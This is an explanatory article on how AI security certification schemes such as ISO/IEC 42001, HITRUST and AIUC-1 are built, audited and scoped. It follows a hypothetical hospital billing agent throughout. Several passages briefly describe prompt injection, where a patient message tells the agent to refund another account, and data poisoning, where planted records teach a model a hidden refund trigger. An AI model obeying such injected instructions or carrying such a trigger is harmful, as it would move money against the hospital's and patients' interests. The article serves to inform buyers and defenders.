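# AI security certification: how assurance schemes are built and what they certify

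## What an assurance scheme is and who takes part in one

In AI security certification, an outside body checks an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against a published list of requirements and issues a document that buyers can read. Most certification is voluntary. It comes from ordinary information security, where software suppliers have long shown customers a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, or a SOC 2 report from an accounting firm. Since the end of 2023, several organisations have added schemes made for AI: ISO/IEC 42001, HITRUST's AI security certification, STAR for AI from the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association), and AIUC-1, which covers only AI agents.

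A hospital's billing office might want to buy an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can act through other software as well as answer questions. The agent would read patients' messages, look up their accounts and issue refunds. The hospital cannot inspect the vendor's code or watch its staff at work. When it asks whether the agent is secure, the vendor sends a certificate. What the hospital can conclude from the certificate depends on who wrote the requirements, who did the checking, and how much of the vendor's business they checked.

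### From the certificate back to the rules

An assurance scheme consists of a control catalogue, which lists the scheme's requirements, and the rules for assessing vendors against it and issuing certificates. A scheme owner writes and maintains the scheme. Under the field's official vocabulary, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020), the owner may be a government authority, a trade association or a certification body, and need not run the scheme itself. A vendor applies for certification and supplies evidence such as policies, system settings, logs and interviews with staff. An auditor, who may be a person or a firm, compares this evidence with the catalogue. Based on the auditor's work, a certification body decides whether the vendor has met the requirements and, if so, issues a certificate, which it can later suspend or withdraw. An accreditation body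 checks that the certification body is competent and impartial.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations fill most of these roles. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) only publish the standard. ISO issues no certificates, so a company that claims to be "certified by ISO" is describing its certificate incorrectly. Firms such as the British company BSI do the certifying. In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced that the American accreditation body ANAB had accredited it to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. The British and Dutch accreditation bodies, UKAS and RvA, have also accredited BSI to do so. An international association, the Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI), provides a common framework for such accreditation bodies.

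AIUC-1 has a shorter chain. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. As the security executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC wrote the catalogue, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents it certifies. Outside firms collect evidence and write the audit reports. The American firm Schellman was the first, and BSI now also audits operational controls for the scheme. AIUC itself accredits these firms, so "accredited" has a different meaning here than on BSI's ISO certificates. No body outside the scheme has approved the auditor for this work. Zeltser thinks the most important thing for a buyer to weigh is that one company holds so many of the roles.

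Accreditation is optional, even for bodies that certify to ISO standards. ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves the choice to each certifier, and ISO cautions buyers that a certifier without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. However, nobody has independently confirmed such a certifier's competence. The hospital can use CertSearch, an online database that combines records from accreditation and certification bodies, to check whether a certificate is accredited.

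### The terms on the document

A control is a technical or organisational safeguard meant to prevent, detect or limit a particular harm. For the billing agent, one control might be a cap on the refunds it can issue without a person's approval. Another might be a rule that staff review the agent's permissions every quarter. AIUC-1 contains more than 50 controls.

Scope is the set of systems, sites, activities and dates that a certificate or report covers, and it can leave out much of what the named company does. The ISO/IEC 42001 certification that Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 covered four products, which AWS lists as Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A customer who used a different AWS product for AI could not rely on it. Osome (2026), which sells accounting and incorporation services, holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers its operations, product development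 and use of AI in Singapore, Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates from 2 November 2026 to 1 November 2029. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

Scope is harder to determine for agents because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as one and which agent to submit. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to be wary of a scope described only as "the agent".

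Certification is a statement by a body other than the applicant that specified requirements are met. ISO adds that the certifier must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the product as a user. In one ordinary case, the British Assessment Bureau certified Dynascale, an Isle of Man technology group, to both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 after one combined audit (Isle of Man Today, *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance*, 2026).

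In a self-assessment, the vendor makes the statement about itself, for instance by filling in the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire and publishing the answers. Under ISO's definitions, it is still a self-assessment if a consultant fills in the questionnaire, as long as the consultant acts for the vendor and under its control. The hospital could also send its own security staff to examine the vendor, which ISO calls a second-party assessment because the buyer has a stake in the product.

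Attestation has two meanings. In ISO's vocabulary, it is any formal statement that requirements have been met, and a certificate is one kind. In accounting, it means, more narrowly, an accountant's signed opinion on a company's own description of its system and controls. SOC 2 produces the second kind, which is why the Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Choose the Right AI Standard* (2026) marks SOC 2 "No" in its certification column. A vendor that advertises itself as "SOC 2 certified" has an accountant's report, and the hospital needs to read it because the accountant may have recorded exceptions.

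Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that an auditor or certification body is competent. For example, ANAB accredits BSI, which certifies vendors. The AI standard ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2023, but ISO did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, which sets additional requirements for bodies that certify against it, until July 2025 (ISO, 2025). AWS had announced its certificate eight months earlier. Before ISO/IEC 42006, the published standard for certifiers was ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to all kinds of management systems.

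According to a note in ISO's vocabulary, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. A hospital that wants compensation after a breach therefore has to write that into its contract with the vendor.

### Guidance and schemes

Vendors also cite frameworks that offer no certification. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. It is voluntary guidance on how to identify and reduce the risks of AI. A vendor that declares itself "aligned" with the framework has assessed itself. The framework still reaches buyers indirectly, through certification schemes that draw on it. According to Schellman, AIUC-1 puts into practice material from NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001, and two public lists of attacks and weaknesses, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs.

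The five main schemes do lead to a document, though what it covers varies a good deal.

| Scheme | Owner | Launched | What the document covers | Kind of evidence | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | December 2023 | The management system by which an organisation runs its AI | Two-stage audit, then yearly surveillance audits | A certification body |
| SOC 2 | American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) | 2011 | A service company's controls over a described system | Accountant's examination of the description and the controls | An accounting firm |
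| HITRUST AI security certification | HITRUST | 2024 | A deployed AI system and its supporting environment | Control scores that an outside assessor validates | HITRUST |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | 2025 | A provider's AI services | Published self-assessment; outside audit at the higher level | The vendor for a self-assessment; a certification body for an audit |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | 2025 | An AI agent | Audit of controls and adversarial testing | AIUC |

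The hospital asked about one agent, and AIUC-1 is the only scheme in the table that certifies an agent. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would cover how the vendor manages its AI work in general, and a SOC 2 report might cover a system that includes the agent only as a small part or not at all.

### Why vendors pay for a voluntary certificate

A company that ignores a voluntary framework usually faces no penalty from a regulator, as the Cloud Security Alliance observes, but it can lose business if its customers expect or require one. Many buyers put their demands into a questionnaire. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), which a coalition of American healthcare organisations wrote for hospitals and other buyers, has an appendix of about fifteen pages of questions for AI vendors. The guide's model contract language covers ownership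 of data, limits on using that data to train AI, product updates, performance standards and liability.

A vendor with two hundred hospital customers might receive two hundred such lists, each worded a little differently, and have to answer them one by one. With a certificate, the vendor goes through one audit and sends every customer the same document. This is the economic case for third-party assurance in general, and vendors make it openly. Airship (2026), which sells customer-experience software, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a way for enterprises to "streamline procurement". The Cloud Security Alliance includes organisations under pressure from customers or procurement teams among those that AIUC-1 suits. Both have something to sell, but Zeltser, who is much less enthusiastic about AIUC-1, also thinks the clearest reason for a vendor to seek it would be that buyers ask for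 it.

The saving is only partial. The healthcare guide treats a vendor's security attestations as one of several things to examine, along with others such as the model's explainability and fail-safes. Buyers also want different documents. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a business that starts work towards ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI features of a single product. Partway through, it learns that a large customer in another region insists on SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 because the AI draws on shared datasets. The business then has to change the scope or start again.

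Official figures on adoption are much better for the older standards than for the AI ones. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) counts more than 3.28 million valid accredited certificates at the end of 2025 across the ISO management standards it covers. About 2.95 million of them are for three standards, on quality, environmental management and workplace safety. Information security has far fewer, with 96,709 certificates under ISO/IEC 27001 in the previous year's survey, as reproduced in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). The 2025 edition was the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001, so it cannot yet show a trend for that standard, and it excludes certificates from unaccredited certifiers. For AIUC-1, the audit firm Sensiba cites a consortium of more than 250 security leaders who back the standard, which indicates interest among likely buyers but not how many agents hold the certificate.

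### What AI adds to ordinary IT security

Much of the billing agent's protection comes from familiar measures such as access controls, encryption and backups, which an auditor can check much as in any other software. The model itself is harder to check, partly because its outputs vary. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request for a refund may be refused one time and granted the next. Suppose an attack works, on average, once in a hundred attempts. A tester who tries it once will very probably see it fail, but an attacker who tries it a hundred times has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

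An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means putting text in an AI system's input that makes the system follow the attacker's instructions. The billing agent has to read patients' messages, and one of them might tell it to refund a different account. A firewall offers little protection because the hospital wants to let patients' messages in.

A finding may stop being true when the agent changes. The healthcare guide notes that AI supply chains may span several vendors, open-source components and cloud providers. If the agent's vendor rents its model from another company, that company may replace the model between audits. AIUC's response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, lists changes that should lead to a fresh assessment: a new model version, altered instructions to the model, additional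 tools and wider permissions. An agent in active development could go through several of these in a year. AIUC retests agents every quarter, but the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser suggests that buyers ask for the latest retest.

Finally, an agent takes actions, so an attacker who fools a billing agent can make it send money, while a fooled chatbot only gives a wrong answer. AIUC's response describes a similar case, in which the objective is that the agent uses only approved payment tools and stays within its transaction limits. The evidence includes the configuration of those limits and records of the agent's calls to each tool, and an independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed the limits. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot show whether such a deployment is properly controlled. The company has an interest in saying so because it sells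 assessments of whole agents, but the refund ceiling supports its argument, since it is set in the software around the model and an auditor who examined only the model would not see it.

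## How a list of AI security controls is written

An auditor will check for a limit on the billing agent's refunds only if the scheme's control catalogue requires one. The people who write the catalogue therefore decide much of what a certificate can prove. They choose the kind of system and the threats to cover, collect existing guidance, discard what is out of scope, write the requirements, consult outsiders, match the result to other frameworks, and revise it. HITRUST, a Texas company that runs its own security certification programme, has described how it did this for its AI requirements in enough published detail to follow step by step.

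### Choosing the system and the threats

HITRUST certifies deployed AI systems, and only for the organisations that provide them. A company whose software sends online reviews to an OpenAI model for analysis qualifies, even though it did not train the model. A job board whose staff upload résumés to a chatbot by hand does not qualify, because it has no AI system of its own. So the billing agent's vendor could apply, but the hospital could not.

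HITRUST compared 22 publications to choose the threats. It removed those that did not concern the security of deployed systems and those that applied to users of AI in general, according to its *Appendix AI security threats*. The thirteen that remained include prompt injection, data poisoning, model theft, and "excessive agency", in which an AI system takes actions that its developer did not intend, often because it has more permissions than it needs.

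HITRUST treated heavy discussion of a threat across the publications as a sign of high risk, and little or no discussion as a sign of low risk. This measures what security writers worry about, which may differ from what attackers do. The publications are also not all independent of each other. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, each wrote three of them.

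### From 21 documents to 44 requirements

For the safeguards, HITRUST analysed 21 documents, many of which were also on its list of sources about threats. Five came from companies (Anecdotes, Databricks, Google, HiddenLayer and Snowflake), four from ISO and IEC, four from OWASP, and most of the rest from government bodies such as NIST, ENISA and the US National Security Agency.

HITRUST then discarded three kinds of recommendations. Some had nothing to do with the security of deployed AI systems. Some applied to anyone who uses AI, and HITRUST planned to put those in a later version of its general framework, the HITRUST CSF. Others dealt with ordinary IT threats that AI neither creates nor worsens, such as source code leaking from a badly configured repository.

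HITRUST could drop the ordinary IT threats because a vendor can take the AI assessment only together with one of three general security assessments, called e1, i1 and r2. The e1 has 44 requirements and the i1 has 182. The AI assessment adds at most 44, so the smallest combination, with the e1, has at most 88.

HITRUST used its comparison of the 21 documents partly to learn which safeguards organisations generally do and do not use, so common practice influenced the list. It did not try to include every safeguard, and one that works well but that few organisations have adopted could be left out at this stage. HITRUST also interviewed some of the documents' authors and drew on a working group of nine people, listing members from Databricks, Microsoft, AWS, Johnson & Johnson and several other companies. These members know how AI systems run in practice, but those whose employers sell AI services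 also have an interest in requirements that their employers can meet.

The number of AI requirements depends on the type of system. A system built on hand-written rules has 27, a predictive model has 36 to 40, and a generative model has 41 to 44. The billing agent uses a generative model, and all 44 requirements apply if its vendor trained the model on confidential patient data or has the agent retrieve such data to answer questions.

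### Data poisoning, from source to final wording

In data poisoning, an attacker controls part of the data a model learns from. The attacker might plant records that teach a billing model to treat an odd phrase as approval for a refund. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a guide that HITRUST lists as a source, places this threat in the engineering environment, where staff collect, store and prepare the data.

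Several of HITRUST's sources recommend checking the data before using it. ENISA's 2021 report on machine learning lists, as a control, methods to "clean the training dataset from suspicious samples". Databricks recommends quality checks on incoming data. HITRUST cites both next to its own requirement, along with passages from OWASP, NIST and others, and often identifies the exact bullet point.

In the final text, the vendor must check data before use for "suspicious unexpected values or patterns" and remove what it finds. HITRUST broadened ENISA's recommendation, so the check covers the original training data, any data used to adapt the model later, and any data the system retrieves while answering. HITRUST also divided the requirement into four parts, one for each kind of data and one for the removal, so that an assessor can examine each separately.

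If the billing agent's vendor rents its model, it may have no access to the original training data. HITRUST classes the requirement as fully "inheritable", so the vendor can rely on the model supplier's assessment if that assessment covered the requirement and the supplier takes part in HITRUST's inheritance programme. Of the 44 requirements, 25 are at least partly inheritable.

HITRUST's requirement does not specify how many poisoned samples a vendor's check must catch. The vendor may use manual inspection or statistical methods. In HITRUST's example of an audit test, the assessor reviews the system to confirm that the vendor checks the data and removes anomalies. A vendor could pass that test with a script that runs every time but misses any well-disguised sample. HITRUST's scoring system has a level for vendors that measure how well a control works, but the requirement contains no target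 for them to meet.

HITRUST also requires organisations to evaluate, at least twice a year, whether they need extra measures to protect their models against poisoning, such as adversarial training, in which developers train the model on examples of attacks. Organisations must then carry out the measures they judge necessary. The requirement applies only to non-generative models, so the billing agent is exempt.

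Searching for odd values is one of several defences. Guidance published in May 2025 through the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) also recommends digital signatures and records of where data came from. HITRUST has separate requirements on trusted data sources and on the origin of models and other AI components.

### Two other ways to organise a catalogue

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is much longer. The new version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243 in the 2025 original (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The length comes mostly from ordinary IT security. The matrix contains all of the Alliance's older catalogue for cloud services, with controls for data centres, staff and encryption keys. Only one domain, Model Security, is entirely new, and it has 13 controls.

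The Cloud Security Alliance divides duties among five roles: the company that makes the model, the one that builds an application on it, the one that connects services together, the cloud provider, and the customer. The hospital, as a customer, has a role in this catalogue but not in HITRUST's. The *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) makes customers responsible for controls over their own use of AI.

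The roles make less difference in some domains than in others. Much of the audit guidance in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) repeats what the Alliance gives to every provider. For the control on audit policies, the main addition is that model providers' policies should cover the model's development, from the selection of training data to testing.

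AIUC-1 is closer to HITRUST's list in size. The July 2026 text that AIUC sent to the Financial Stability Board has 51 active requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and risks to society. Each requirement is a sentence or two long and has "should" controls, which describe the expected measures. Most also have "may" controls, which are supplementary.

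The most relevant requirement for the billing agent is D003, which covers unsafe tool calls. Its "should" controls include checks on each call and caps on transactions, but human approval of sensitive operations is only a "may". A vendor could therefore earn the certificate for an agent that sends refunds within its limits without human approval. AIUC also treats some whole requirements as optional, including one on flagging high-risk outputs for human review, so vendors don't have to meet all 51.

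No requirement in AIUC-1 mentions poisoned training data. The closest are due diligence on the model's supplier and optional checks that nobody has tampered with the model. This is because AIUC certifies agents, whose vendors often use another company's model, while HITRUST also has to cover organisations that train their own.

The wording of requirements ranges from having a policy to having outsiders test the system every three months.

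| Catalogue and requirement | Words from the text | Who does the work | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC, E010 | "Establish and implement an AI acceptable use policy" | The vendor | No interval |
| Cloud Security Alliance, A&A-01 | "audit and assurance policies and procedures" | The provider | Yearly review |
| HITRUST, security evaluations | "AI red teaming, penetration testing" | The vendor | Before new models, and yearly |
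| Cloud Security Alliance, A&A-02 | "independent audit and assurance assessments" | An independent assessor | Yearly |
| AIUC, D004 | "Appoint expert third-parties to evaluate tool calls" | Outside testers | Every three months |

A vendor can satisfy the first row with a document and some means of enforcing it, but it can satisfy the last only by letting other people try to misuse its agent four times a year. None of the five requirements limits the share of attacks that may succeed.

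### Prescriptive requirements and principles

A prescriptive requirement specifies a safeguard or activity, such as a transaction cap or a yearly test. A principle-based requirement specifies the result and lets the vendor choose how to achieve it.

HITRUST argues for prescriptive controls because, in its view, the industry has plenty of AI standards but lacks a consistent way to measure whether companies have put them into practice. It contrasts its own list with ISO/IEC 42001, which covers too many kinds of risk to address any of them in depth and has organisations consider whether climate change is relevant to them. Two auditors are more likely to agree on whether a filter was switched on than on whether a vendor's protection is "appropriate".

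HITRUST sells prescriptive assessments, but the people who use them still seem to want more detail. In 2026 it proposed changes to its general requirements because AI was helping attackers find software flaws faster. It received more than 70 comments from assessors, assessed companies and organisations that rely on its reports. The commenters supported the direction of the changes but asked for clearer wording and more guidance on how to interpret and test the requirements.

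The case for principles is that a good safeguard in one system may be useless or unworkable in another. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposed that actions with serious consequences should have controls suited to the risk, which might be a person's advance approval, limits on value, or automated monitoring, depending on the system. An agent that makes thousands of tiny payments a day cannot wait for a person to approve each one, but a low limit on value may protect it well enough. AIUC also warned that if many institutions depend on a few testing methods, they may all share the same false confidence. It said it had kept its recommendations vendor-neutral because it has a commercial interest.

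Prescriptive lists also age. New attacks appear between revisions, and a vendor may go on meeting a requirement that no longer helps much.

The catalogues mix principles with prescriptions. AIUC-1's D003 starts with a result, that tool calls should not execute unauthorised actions, and then lists measures such as transaction caps without giving an amount. HITRUST requires vendors to filter what users send to the model, but the vendor decides what the filter looks for, and the suggested audit test is a review of the system's settings. The prescriptive wording mostly fixes the activity and how often it happens. Nobody knows whether the filter stops prompt injection until someone attacks it, and the same is true of a method the vendor chose under a principle. Prescription seems to work best for safeguards that an auditor can confirm directly, such as a refund ceiling. For attacks that change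 from month to month, a stated result with regular testing is probably more useful than a detailed description of the defence.

### Public catalogues from ETSI and NIST

Standards bodies and government agencies also write catalogues, which certification schemes can adopt. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, in late 2025. The standard closely follows a voluntary code of practice that the UK government completed in January 2025 (Woolslayer, 2026, *Europe's New AI Security Standard*). It covers a system from design to retirement, using "shall" for mandatory provisions and "should" for recommended ones.

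ETSI's standard requires developers and operators to publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities. Developers must test a system's security before release, and operators are expected to test it again before deployment. A major update counts as a new release for security purposes. ETSI encourages using independent testers. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells vulnerability disclosure programmes and AI testing, and naturally emphasises those parts of the standard.

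The standard's mandatory wording makes it suitable for assessing compliance, but it is not itself a legal obligation. In early 2026, Woolslayer expected EU member states to adopt it as a national standard by late that year and thought it would probably influence audits and purchasing.

NIST has taken a different approach, using control overlays. An overlay is a selection of controls from an existing catalogue, adjusted for one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of AI overlays based on SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls for information systems. They would cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The *SAFEAI Full Report* from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, describes a related method, which uses MITRE ATLAS to select controls based on NIST's standards.

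NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 with three areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. Scheme owners have begun to refer to the profile. HITRUST, for example, describes its 2026 proposals as supporting Defend and Thwart. Like NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the overlays and the profile are guidance and come with no certification.

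### What a crosswalk shows

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another, which helps a vendor see how much of its work for one will count towards the other. Reavis (2025), in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping*, recommends the Cloud Security Alliance's crosswalk as a quick way to find gaps. The crosswalk also points to controls in two older ISO security standards that might fill some of those gaps.

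For version 1.1, the Alliance compared its 247 controls with five frameworks, including AIC4, a German government catalogue for AI cloud services. The percentages below come from Bregkou and are shares of the Alliance's controls.

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 59% | 39% | 2% |
| AIUC-1, second quarter of 2026 | 28% | 30% | 42% |
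| EU AI Act | 20% | 45% | 34% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | 7% | 48% | 45% |

ISO/IEC 42001 has a full counterpart for 59 per cent of the Alliance's controls, but the comparison does not measure how much of ISO/IEC 42001 the matrix covers. A large gap may be deliberate. Of the 104 controls missing from AIUC-1, 97 concern matters such as physical security and staffing, which AIUC leaves to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. For this reason, the Alliance rates its alignment with AIUC-1 as "High" despite the low figure in the first column.

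Matching individual controls requires judgement. Bregkou counts a control against prompt injection among the seven that AIUC-1 lacks for other reasons, but the July release of AIUC-1 requires vendors to monitor for prompt injection attempts and to filter inputs in real time. Someone who read the Alliance's control broadly could have recorded a partial gap instead.

Crosswalks can also contain plain mistakes. In HITRUST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, clause 4 appears under two titles, "Context of the organization" and "Governance implications of the organizational use of AI". The second closely resembles the title of ISO/IEC 38507, another standard on HITRUST's source list, so the rows that use it probably refer to the wrong document. A vendor should check each match it relies on against the original texts. Even a correct match shows only that two requirements are similar, and an auditor still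 has to find out whether the vendor meets either of them.

### Revision and the 97 per cent claim

Scheme owners revise their catalogues often. AIUC, which keeps a public history of changes to AIUC-1, merged two of its requirements into others in early 2026. In version 11.8.0 of its framework, HITRUST added a mapping to OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language models, and it planned to include the changes from its 2026 consultation in version 11.9.

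A revision can change the kind of evidence a vendor needs. In its two smaller general assessments, HITRUST used to require that outsiders' access be "limited to the minimum necessary" and end when they no longer needed it. The new requirement is that the organisation make sure outside parties with access meet the security levels in their contracts, and review independent evidence of this every year. That evidence can be another certificate, so an assessor may now look at a supplier's paperwork instead of limits on access.

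HITRUST bases some of its revisions on a quarterly analysis of threats. HITRUST (2026) announced in April that its AI certification had maintained "over 97% coverage" of the AI attack techniques observed in the first three months of the year. The figure describes the share of techniques covered, though a buyer might take it to mean that certified systems stop 97 per cent of attacks.

The analysis behind the announcement apparently measures only whether each attack technique is covered, meaning that at least one HITRUST requirement corresponds to it. HITRUST (2026) reviewed 4,761 articles about threats and almost 400,000 indicators of attack techniques. It sorted these using MITRE's databases, which list possible mitigations for each technique, and matched the mitigations to its own requirements.

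MITRE lists user training and deepfake detection as mitigations for phishing with AI. HITRUST matches both to a single AI requirement, which provides for yearly training of data scientists, security staff, and the teams that build and deploy AI. Those groups do not include an accounts clerk who gets a call in a faked voice. The clerk may receive phishing training under HITRUST's general assessments, but the match does not show that training prevents the fraud or that anyone has a tool to detect the fake.

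Coverage is the share of attack techniques for which a catalogue has a requirement, so it doesn't measure how often those requirements stop an attack. Suppose attackers use 100 techniques equally often, a catalogue has requirements for 97 of them, and the other three always succeed. Coverage is 97 per cent whether the requirements stop all, half or none of the attempts they address, but attackers would succeed 3, 51.5 or 100 per cent of the time respectively. Measuring that success rate would require trying the techniques against certified systems, and HITRUST's analysis contains no such trials. The coverage figure also describes the catalogue rather than any particular vendor, because a vendor can obtain the certificate without fully implementing every requirement.

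The mapping is still useful to the catalogue's writers, because a technique with no matching requirement may reveal a gap. But it is a weak measure of protection, as HITRUST's own figures for its general assessments illustrate. The e1, with 44 requirements, covers 98.19 per cent of observed techniques, and the i1, with 182, covers 100 per cent. If coverage measured protection, the i1's 138 extra requirements would add less than two percentage points.

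## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 specifies how an organisation must choose its safeguards, put them in place and check the results, but it leaves most of the choice to the organisation. The policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews by which an organisation runs its AI work make up its AI management system. Any organisation that develops, sells or only uses AI can apply for a certificate, including the billing agent's vendor and the hospital.

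### What a management system contains

The vendor first decides which products and activities its management system will cover. Top management adopts an AI policy that sets the vendor's aims for its AI and commits the vendor to meeting its obligations. Management also assigns responsibilities, so that somebody has the authority to delay a release or accept a risk.

The vendor then assesses its risks. It sets criteria for which risks it can accept, works out what could go wrong, and estimates how likely and how serious each problem would be. It can respond by adding a safeguard, dropping the risky feature, passing some of the cost to an insurer, or accepting the risk.

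The standard also requires an assessment of the consequences for individuals, groups and society, called an impact assessment. The vendor's risk assessment might focus on money lost to false refunds, while the impact assessment would have to cover the patient who is asked to pay a bill she has already paid.

The vendor must also check its own work. In an internal audit, people who are independent of the work under review compare what the vendor does with the standard and with the vendor's own rules. Top managers then use the audit results and other evidence in a management review to decide what to change. When the vendor finds it has broken a requirement, it must take corrective action, which means removing the cause. For example, staff might miss a quarterly review of the agent's permissions because the only employee who knew how to do it was on leave. Doing the review late would fix that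 lapse, but the corrective action would be to train a second employee.

### Annex A and the statement of applicability

The standard has its own control catalogue, Annex A, which contains 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), an account by an auditor at Schellman. The examples below apply these controls to the billing agent.

| Area | Controls | Example for the agent's vendor |
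|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Record the data, tools and computing that the agent depends on |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess how the agent's errors could affect patients |
| Life cycle | 9 | Test the agent before release and log its operation |
| Data | 5 | Record where the data came from |
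| Information for users and others | 4 | Plan how to tell customers about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Keep the agent to its intended use |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Agree with the model's supplier who is responsible for what |

No control in Annex A has security as its main subject, although several are relevant to it. Some of the matches in HITRUST's crosswalk are close. Its requirement to log an AI system's inputs and outputs, for instance, corresponds to an Annex A control on event logs. But its requirement on adversarial testing matches only a general paragraph about planning and controlling operations.

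A company may leave out Annex A controls that it does not need. It checks its chosen safeguards against the annex for omissions, then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it has included and excluded. A vendor that trains no models might exclude some of the controls on data for development. It might also add a control from another catalogue, such as a filter against prompt injection. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore have quite different safeguards.

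The certificate normally gives only the version of the statement of applicability, not its contents. The *Certificate of Registration* (2025) that the audit firm A-LIGN issued to the software company Automation Anywhere on 21 October 2025 refers to version 1.2, dated 4 June 2025. A buyer would need the statement itself to find out which controls the company had chosen. The company can revise its controls before the certificate expires in October 2028, so the buyer should also ask whether there is a newer version.

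### From document review to surveillance

The certification audit has two stages. Stage 1 usually takes one or two days, according to Sigman, and concentrates on the design of the management system. The auditor reads the company's policies and other documents and judges whether it is ready for the full audit. A vendor that had never done an internal audit would probably learn in Stage 1 that it had to do one before the full audit.

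Stage 2 typically lasts one to three weeks, depending on the scope. The auditor interviews staff, watches them work and collects evidence that the company follows its procedures and has put its chosen controls in place. The auditor rarely has time to look at everything, so they take samples.

Suppose the vendor's rules require a security review before every change to the agent, but last year the vendor skipped the review for six of its 60 changes. If the auditor picks eight changes at random, there is about a 41 per cent chance that the sample includes none of those six and the auditor sees no problem. A larger sample would reduce that chance but take longer to check.

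An auditor who finds a skipped review records a nonconformity, meaning that the company has not met a requirement. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, a nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. One skipped review would probably be minor, but a failure to carry out any internal audits would be major. The certification body must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformities before granting the certificate, but it can accept a plan to correct minor ones. The people who make the final certification decision must not have taken part in the audit.

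The yearly surveillance audits are shorter. According to Sigman, they concentrate on the clauses about operation, evaluation and improvement, and on a sample of the Annex A controls. The company needs another full audit to renew the certificate.

Auditors of management systems often say that they check "effectiveness", a word that can mislead buyers. *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, repeats the definition ISO uses across its management standards, the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". The company makes the plan, so if a vendor planned to test its agent for prompt injection twice a year and fix the worst problems, and did both, the process was effective in this sense, even if many attacks still succeed.

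### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

An auditor who knows management systems but not AI could easily accept a weak risk assessment. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that the standard for certifiers sets specific competence criteria because AI management systems are a new certification market. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to hold the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before ISO had published the final text.

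The standard (ISO, 2025) requires certifiers to manage conflicts of interest and has separate sections on general and specific technical competence. It also covers the use of outside experts, remote audits, the sampling of sites at companies with several, and the contents of the certificate.

Audit time takes up the most space in the standard. A mandatory annex on how to determine it and a second annex of worked examples fill 14 pages, slightly more than the main requirements. Without such rules, a certifier could charge less by spending fewer days at the company, and the auditor in the example above might have time to check only four changes. The standard has no section on testing how an AI system behaves. An auditor may examine the vendor's test results but does not have to attack the agent.

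### How a company can conform with a known weakness

Suppose the vendor tests the billing agent for prompt injection and finds that a planted instruction produces a false refund in 3 of 100 attempts. The vendor has already capped refunds at $100. It considers having a person approve every refund but decides this would make the agent too slow to be useful.

The vendor expects about 500 attempts a year. If 3 per cent succeed and each refund is $100, the expected loss is $1,500 a year. Management has already approved criteria that allow the head of product to accept any risk with an expected loss below $10,000 a year. The head of product accepts this risk, records the reasons, and arranges for staff to monitor refunds and review the decision in six months. The impact assessment covers the patients whose accounts might show the wrong balance.

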